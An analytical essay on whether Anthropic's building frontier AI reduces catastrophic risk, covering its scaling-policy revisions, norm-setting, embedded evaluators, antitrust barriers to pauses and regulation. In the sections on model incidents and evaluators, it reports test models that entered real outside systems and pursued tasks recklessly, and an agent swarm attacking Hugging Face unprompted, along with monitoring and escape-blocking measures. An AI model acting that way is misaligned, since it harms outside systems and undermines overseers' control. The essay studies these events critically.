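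In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant suggested that someone at the company might put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) and 30% if another company is. Building could then be better than staying out, even though 15% is a terrible risk. A critic answered that Anthropic might not be first, and that its rivals wouldn't stop building if it were. The first participant accepted that the benefit is smaller than 15 percentage points, but said the first such system might strongly affect how people use the technology and what rules they make for it.

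The formula multiplies the gap by $q$ to account for the chance that the lab won't be first. If the five leading companies were equally likely to decide the outcome, $q$ would be 0.2, so a gap of 15 percentage points would lower the total risk by 3 points, and a gap of 5 would lower it by 1. Suppose the lab's presence also speeds up the field enough to add 2 points of risk. Leaving aside the formula's other terms, building would be worthwhile with the larger gap and harmful with the smaller one. So it matters a lot whether the gap is as large as 15 points and whether it lasts.

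### Intentions, practices and systems

The usual evidence for a gap is that Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophe before most of the industry did. But good intentions make a model safer only if they lead to good practices, such as careful testing, strong security and a willingness to delay. Even then, a lab could follow all its procedures and still train a dangerous model, because nobody has a reliable way to check very capable systems. Nobody can measure $r_{\text{own}}$ directly either, so most estimates of the gap are judgments about a lab's people and procedures.

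It is hard to say what could cut the risk in half. Better alignment techniques might, but Anthropic publishes its techniques and hopes its rivals will use them. When a rival adopts one, the rival's risk falls and the gap narrows. This benefits everyone, and the formula includes the benefit under norms, $N$, but a builder can't also count the technique as a lasting advantage over that rival.

A lasting gap would more likely come from precautions that rivals know about but don't want to make sacrifices for. A lab can use computing power for safety research instead of selling it to customers. It can make its models harder to steal, even though this makes work less convenient for its researchers. Most importantly, it can hold back a model when the tests look bad. If most of the gap comes from these precautions, its size depends on how much money and time the lab will give up, and competition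 directly affects that.

### The erosion argument

Critics of the builders argue that competition will gradually make any lab less willing to sacrifice for safety. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of capital, which investors and cloud companies supply because they expect a return. That return has to come from customers, who can switch to whichever lab has the best model. A lab therefore has to release strong models quickly or lose the money it needs to build its next model. Critics also argue that a lab that refused to compromise would fall behind, leaving only labs that had compromised at the frontier, whatever their founders intended.

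OpenAI is the usual precedent. It began as a nonprofit with a safety mission, and Anthropic's founders left it in a dispute that was, by most accounts, partly about safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Whatever its reasons, the board could do little with its formal power to overrule management once the investor and the staff opposed it.

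Anthropic now has a large business to protect. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times the figure from a year earlier, according to its investor page. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and began trading on November 19 (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had recognized part of the danger before the listing. In a message about taking money from Gulf states, he wrote that the prospect of future investment gives investors some soft power over a company, and that Anthropic should hold firm if they tried to use it.

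Anthropic's plans are more worrying than its size. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to build more capable ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, Amodei called for a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent, but until there is such a limit, Anthropic's concern about the danger does little to make its own behavior safer.

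The same filing gives some reason to doubt the erosion argument. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Most of the reported loss came from an accounting change as the company's value rose. A company with this much cash can refuse an investor's demands more easily than one that needs money next month. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing power, six times its cash, so it can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing.

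### The promise about the frontier

Critics also accuse Anthropic of already dropping one constraint. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not pushing the frontier, and at least two other people reported the same impression. One of them recalled from a conversation in October 2022 that Anthropic planned to train models at the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and to wait for a competitor to move first. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best public models.

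Some employees have replied that this was a strategic priority at the time and never an explicit commitment. No public document settles whether Amodei changed course or listeners mistook a plan for a promise. The answer matters more for judging Amodei's honesty than for judging the safety gap. Either the company abandoned a promise under competitive pressure within about 18 months, or it was never bound to the practice that investors took as evidence of a gap.

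### When Anthropic has to pause

Anthropic's main public commitment has been its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy originally required stronger safeguards as models reached higher levels of capability, under a system called AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could give serious help with biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

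The original text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstrips its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Version 2.2 (2025) kept a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that make the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional commitment on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

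An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains the current terms. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

| Version | Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Scaling outstrips its ability to meet the required safety standards | Pause training |
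| 2.2 (2025) | A model could cause catastrophe and the safeguards aren't adequate | Not train or deploy it |
| 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| 3.4 (2026) | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
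| 3.4 (2026) | Any other situation | Nothing in particular, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row covers a close race against careless rivals, where Anthropic has no duty to pause. This is the situation in which a safety gap is supposed to justify building. The top models were nearly tied in the fall of 2026, so Anthropic would have had trouble showing a clear lead. It would also have had trouble showing that every rival was safe. If the race stays like this, any safety advantage in Anthropic's models would have to come from its research, security and monitoring, or from its leaders choosing to wait when no rule requires it.

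Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its tests were ambiguous. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels, such as security against the most capable national intelligence agencies.

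These are serious reasons, and a promise to pause unilaterally could be a bad one if it handed the lead to someone worse. But the change is still evidence of erosion. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Even so, one critic says employees compared the policy more than a dozen times to Ulysses binding himself to the mast. People who joined or supported Anthropic because they believed this had overestimated how firmly the policy bound the company.

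Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In 2024, it moved from comprehensive assessments every three months to every six, saying that the shorter interval favored frequent testing over thorough testing. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That May, the same month it first put its third level of security into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand. Each change had a technical justification, and some later revisions strengthened oversight. Still, the same company wrote the rules, judged whether they had become impractical, and changed them.

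### What Anthropic has refused to do

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence against the erosion argument. Anthropic won a US defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorized for the government's classified networks. But the company prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defense contractors.

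A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss over some principles, but those principles were about what people may do with Claude. They bear on misuse and the concentration of power, and much less on whether anyone can control a system smarter than its developers. In the same week, Anthropic gave up another commitment in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, so its firmness in one area is weak evidence about the other. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said that it contained similar limits. If it does, the two companies differ less than the dispute suggests.

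Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. In November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause terms in version 3.4 did not clearly require any of this.

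Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently don't punish every delay, which is a problem for the erosion argument. But the rise also suggests that they didn't expect this delay to cost much, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing the lead. The new waiting period is better evidence of how far the company will go alone. Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for the whole industry. The difference of 46 to 76 days is roughly the extra caution that Amodei considers wise but won't adopt while rivals are free to go ahead.

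### Who could make Anthropic stop

Anthropic's governance is supposed to protect its mission from this kind of pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He explains that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the platform badly, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other considerations. The structure therefore allows but doesn't require Anthropic's board to choose safety over profit. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

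The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they have general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

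The scaling policy leaves the most important decisions with management too. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's assessment of the risks is adequate. The board and the trust have to approve their decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This check is useful because it applies to the argument that a company in a race will most want to use. But if the founders' judgment changes, the trust may not be able to correct it. Outsiders would have about as much trouble forcing Anthropic to stop as shareholders would have forcing it to be reckless.

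### What the models have done

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reviewed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged this behavior misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment.

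Anthropic's intentions were good, but its test setup failed, and then its models failed too. Its concern for safety had not prevented a kind of accident that also happened to its less safety-focused rivals. The incidents can't show which company's models are safest, because a lab will report more accidents if it runs more tests, looks harder for accidents, or discloses everything it finds. A fair comparison would put every company's models through the same tests and count the attempts as well as the break-ins.

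The companies reacted in similar ways. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior, with an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and calls in a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These practices make both companies safer, but they aren't evidence of a large safety gap between them.

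Outside ratings suggest that the size of the gap depends on the rival. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Judging by these grades, almost nothing would change if OpenAI took Anthropic's place, but the result would be considerably worse if Meta did. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks, the part of the index closest to the catastrophe that builders fear. The grades predate the 2026 incidents and the change to Anthropic's pause terms. They also depend mostly on policies and disclosures, so they are better evidence about companies' practices than about their AI systems.

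In November 2026, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. That could be true even if Anthropic is the safest lab. A builder that accepts a 15% risk has already conceded that it is not safe, but the argument for building requires only that its rivals be less safe.

### If alignment is easy, or very hard

The gap also depends on how much a developer's care can change the outcome. Care makes a large difference only in scenarios between Anthropic's optimistic one, where even a fairly careless company would probably succeed, and its pessimistic one, where even the most careful company would fail.

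Suppose, for illustration, that the risks for a careful lab and its rival are 1% and 2% if alignment is easy, 15% and 30% if it is moderately hard, and 95% and 97% if it is very hard. The gaps are 1, 15 and 2 points, so someone who considers the three cases equally likely should expect a gap of 6 points. If the careful lab had a one-in-five chance of deciding the outcome, it would lower the total risk by 1.2 points, and a slight acceleration of AI development could cancel that reduction.

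There are exceptions when alignment is either easy or very hard. If it is easy, AI systems will do what their owners want, but it still matters who owns them and what the owners allow. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could then be more valuable than its alignment research. If alignment is very hard, the safest lab is the one that recognizes this and stops, but its restraint won't protect anyone if a rival carries on. MIRI expects extinction by default, so it has little reason to care which frontier company is most careful.

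## How far the leading developer sets industry norms

A lab that is only slightly safer than its nearest rival does little to lower the total risk through that difference alone, but it could still lower the risk if rivals copied what it does well. Norm-setting ($N$ in the formula) means a change in rivals' conduct that would have happened later, or not at all, without the leader's example.

The timing matters because most sensible precautions would probably spread eventually. If a lab's example leads others to adopt a precaution a year sooner, the lab can take credit only for that year of extra protection. $N$ can also be negative, since rivals may copy a leader's speed as well as its care.

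### Amodei's account of the race to the top

Amodei gave the fullest version of the argument in November 2026. Amodei wrote that the race to the top means showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to spread them through the rest of the industry. Amodei distinguished this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The approach relies on published techniques, practices that attract talent, and detailed public analyses of risk that help society oversee the whole field.

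Amodei's most specific example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and by Amodei's account many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, X. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Amodei says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

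Amodei says that leading the field gives a developer more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has spent six years managing this tension. He says the company has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall.

This is weak evidence. Amodei doesn't say what X was, which companies became interested, or what they did next, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the story. A recruiter can also take an interest in X without the company changing how it trains its models. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Amodei is better placed than almost anyone to have seen it work.

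Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races toward superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals follow it in both races. This is a bad trade for anyone who agrees with Mowshowitz that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei concedes, in a footnote to his essay, that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

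This concession weakens the case for leading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's example removes 3 points of risk and its acceleration adds 2, while a close follower's example removes 2 points and its acceleration adds half a point. The follower then reduces risk by 1.5 points and the leader by only 1. To justify leading, a builder has to argue that the extra influence removes more risk than the extra acceleration adds, and Amodei doesn't compare the two in his account.

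### How an example spreads

Competition for staff probably has the most effect on practices that candidates can see. A researcher with three job offers can read each company's published safety policy but can't easily find out how well each one protects its models from theft. Mowshowitz likes this competition but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. Staff could also lose bargaining power. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and companies that need fewer engineers will have less reason to care what engineers think.

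Customers will pay for safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files, and if one company offers this, the others have to follow. But a model is no more useful to a bank because its developer has lowered the chance of human extinction, so customers put little pressure on companies to reduce the largest risks, and some discourage it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon quickly signed with OpenAI.

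Rivals can easily adopt published techniques, and there are clear cases where they have. In 2023, Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to pick out recognizable concepts inside a small language model, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published larger versions of the same work. But researchers outside the big companies had reported similar results a few weeks before Anthropic did, so the method might have spread anyway. Safety techniques can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research and later made ChatGPT a product people wanted to use.

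Journalists can compare companies' promises with each other and with what the companies later do. This gives a company that has promised to match a rival a reason to follow through. Press scrutiny works less well on anything that takes inside knowledge to judge, so a company can often satisfy journalists with a policy that has the right name.

Law can extend a practice to companies that don't care about recruits, customers or the press. A legislator who wants to require the practice can point to a company that already follows it and is still in business. If a lab's example leads to a law, the formula should count the benefit under either norms or regulation, because counting it under both would make building look better than it is.

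### A test with two cases

Builders tend to credit Anthropic with any good practice that its rivals adopted later. Four questions help to check such a claim:

1. Who acted first?
2. Did rivals adopt the substance of the practice or only its label?
3. Does another cause explain the change?
4. Did the practice survive competition?

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding if it finds them. The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a nonprofit team that tested companies' models but didn't build frontier AI itself. It proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company would say in advance which capabilities its protections couldn't handle, test for them as its models grew, and stop scaling if they appeared before better protections were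 ready.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on September 19, 2023, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta and xAI promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

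The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023 and asked the leading companies to publish their policies beforehand. Only days before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its framework. The British request used the phrase "responsible capability scaling", so officials may well have been passing on ARC Evals' idea, with Anthropic's policy as proof that a company could accept it. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would still have had a proposal and Britain would still have held a summit, but companies could more easily have called the proposal impractical.

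Rivals adopted the substance to different degrees. OpenAI's first framework rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk and barred the release of any model that still rated high after safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version defined the capabilities to watch for but left much of the response for later. xAI's first draft applied only to unspecified future models.

Competition then weakened the most demanding part of the original idea, that a company would stop when its protections fell behind. In early 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment. Companies still publish frameworks, test for dangerous capabilities and report some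 of the results, which few of them did before 2023. But no leading company now promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI and Google to adopt safety frameworks some months earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps sped up companies with less interest in safety by longer. This is a real but modest benefit. ARC Evals also deserves part of the credit, which is evidence that an organization can influence industry norms without building frontier AI.

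### Embedded evaluators

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why these tests miss a lot. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, and a final test can't show whether the company monitors every place it uses a model.

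In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Altman promised this kind of access at OpenAI the same weekend.

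Anthropic made the pledge first, but a METR employee had already suggested in an online discussion that a lab could let someone from METR sit inside it and observe. The employee had also said that labs' willingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. In a similar discussion, an Anthropic employee had argued that no outside group was yet able to do a strong audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a later pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

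An incident that summer also explains some of the change. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei gave this as a main reason for the new plan, and it put more pressure on OpenAI than on anyone else. OpenAI might have let in more outsiders that fall whatever Anthropic did. But the incident alone doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access, or why he did so within a day or so of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's influence on the form and timing of the promise is hard to doubt.

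Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's program came a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The assessors and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe terms narrower than Altman had promised.

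| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
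| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says their access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind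 of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a firm conclusion.

OpenAI therefore adopted the label almost at once and part of the substance within about two months. That part is useful because Transluce can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord of September 29 and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

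That accord may influence the other companies more than Anthropic's example does. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. An outside auditor could meet the accord's terms with far less access than an employee has, so Google, Meta and xAI signing it isn't evidence that they have adopted what Anthropic proposed.

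Anthropic's version also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, and it exposes a conflict within the race to the top, because the more evaluators learn about what makes a leading lab fast, the less they can publish without speeding up other developers.

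Funding could also limit how the practice develops. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. METR, by comparison, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If rivals copy the Accenture arrangement, much of the industry's outside scrutiny could come from a firm that makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI.

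It is too early to say whether embedded evaluation will survive competition. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, and no company has yet had to choose between acting on an evaluator's unwelcome finding and going ahead with an important release.

### Norms that add risk

Leading developers also set harmful norms, and these sometimes spread faster than safety norms. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT existed but kept it from the general public, partly out of caution. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas it took eight months to follow Anthropic with a safety framework. The chatbot case passes the test more clearly than either of the safety cases because OpenAI acted first, Google copied the substance, nothing else explains the timing nearly as well, and companies have released chatbots quickly ever since.

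A less obvious example is the clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival does. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its policy saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since its own addition to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own versions within six months. They may have come up with the idea independently, because every company in a race has the same reason to want such a clause. But if Anthropic gets credit for frameworks because it published first, it should also get some of the blame for this clause.

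These clauses are fairly defended as more honest than a promise to hold back whatever happens, which a company may break under pressure. OpenAI also said that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The danger is that if every company has such a clause, one careless release could allow a second company to relax its safeguards, which could give a third an excuse to do the same.

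A successful example can also make governments less willing to pass laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the White House accord as self-regulation in response to the industry's worst run of safety failures. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. If a few companies' visible good conduct delays a law that would have bound every company, the harm could outweigh all the good their example did.

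### What example cannot achieve without agreement

Companies most readily copy practices that require little sacrifice. Publishing a framework takes some staff time. Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, costs revenue. A company that pauses development could lose its place at the frontier. In a 2023 open letter signed by tens of thousands of people, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

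An agreement would solve this, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop making new products.

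Felstead works through a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
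| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | More defensible than a formal pact, but one lab's failed test still limits another lab's output |
| The labs formally agree to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed. Courts might not accept safety as a defense. Felstead cites a case in which engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Frontier AI may be different enough for a court to be more lenient, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

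In September 2026, chatbot subscribers tried to apply this law to the race to the top. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that they sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's essay only days earlier.

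The suit is awkward for builders because the race to the top works when one company announces a practice and its rivals publicly match it, and a plaintiff can describe this as collusion. Publicly supporting an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and according to Felstead's analysis, a company that slows down by its own decision faces little legal risk. But the charge of collusion becomes more plausible the more closely the companies' restraint affects what they sell and when. Adopting embedded evaluators is fairly safe, while a series of matching delays would be much riskier.

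Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Felstead opposes a general exemption and thinks regulators could help by saying how they would judge a safety pause. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The White House accord commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, but it doesn't require them to stop at defined thresholds.

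A leading developer's example can still prepare the way for an agreement. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. If METR or a similar group had deep access at every leading company, a government that wanted to impose a pause would already have people in place to check compliance. For that purpose, evaluators' narrow access at OpenAI is a larger problem than it looks, because an evaluator who sees only one training run can't tell whether the company has started another.

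## Whether regulation is feasible without insider expertise

A law could require frontier developers to stop at a defined threshold and avoid the antitrust problems that an agreement between them might cause. Builders argue that governments need help from safety-focused companies to make such laws work, because people outside the industry know too little about frontier models. If they are right, an organization that abstains gives up some influence over regulation, which is the term $P$ in the formula.

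Regulators need things that AI companies have, but OpenAI, Google and Meta would still employ many insiders if no safety-focused lab existed. For $P$ to be large, a safety-focused lab has to offer help that its rivals wouldn't give and that a government couldn't get another way.

### Three tasks and three assets

Insiders can help draft, pass and enforce rules. They can bring technical skill, access to internal models and records, and credibility with legislators when they say a rule is workable.

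| Task | What it needs most | How to get it without building |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Technical skill | Hire former lab staff, or consult academics and independent evaluators |
| Passing | Votes, and someone with the standing to answer claims that the rule is unworkable | Public pressure, or testimony from former employees |
| Enforcing | Access, and enough skill to use it | Legal powers of inspection, and protection for whistleblowers |

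Technical skill is the easiest asset for a regulator to find outside the labs. A government can hire engineers who have left a lab, although their knowledge slowly goes out of date. Those engineers lose their inside access when they leave, so a regulator also needs a legal right to inspect, the company's consent, or current employees who will report what they see. A company's standing with legislators is harder to replace. If four companies tell a legislature that a rule would ruin them, a professor can say that they are exaggerating, but a fifth company that already follows the rule is much more convincing.

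Governments, nonprofits and labs hire from the same small group of people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, lists where its contributors went after working on it. One is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under that law. Another is at Anthropic, and one of the advisers is at OpenAI. So a government can hire people with this expertise without anyone's permission, but it may not keep them for long.

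### Who drafted the existing rules

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, came mostly from outside the industry. Its sponsors in 2024 were advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

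Newsom then asked a group led by three academics for advice, and their report proposed the approach behind SB 53. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they say. The drafters didn't need to know which tests would catch a dangerous model, because the law requires each company to choose its tests and publish its plan. This made SB 53 much easier to write, but it left the difficult judgments to the officials who enforce it, who still have to work out whether a company's safety plan is any good.

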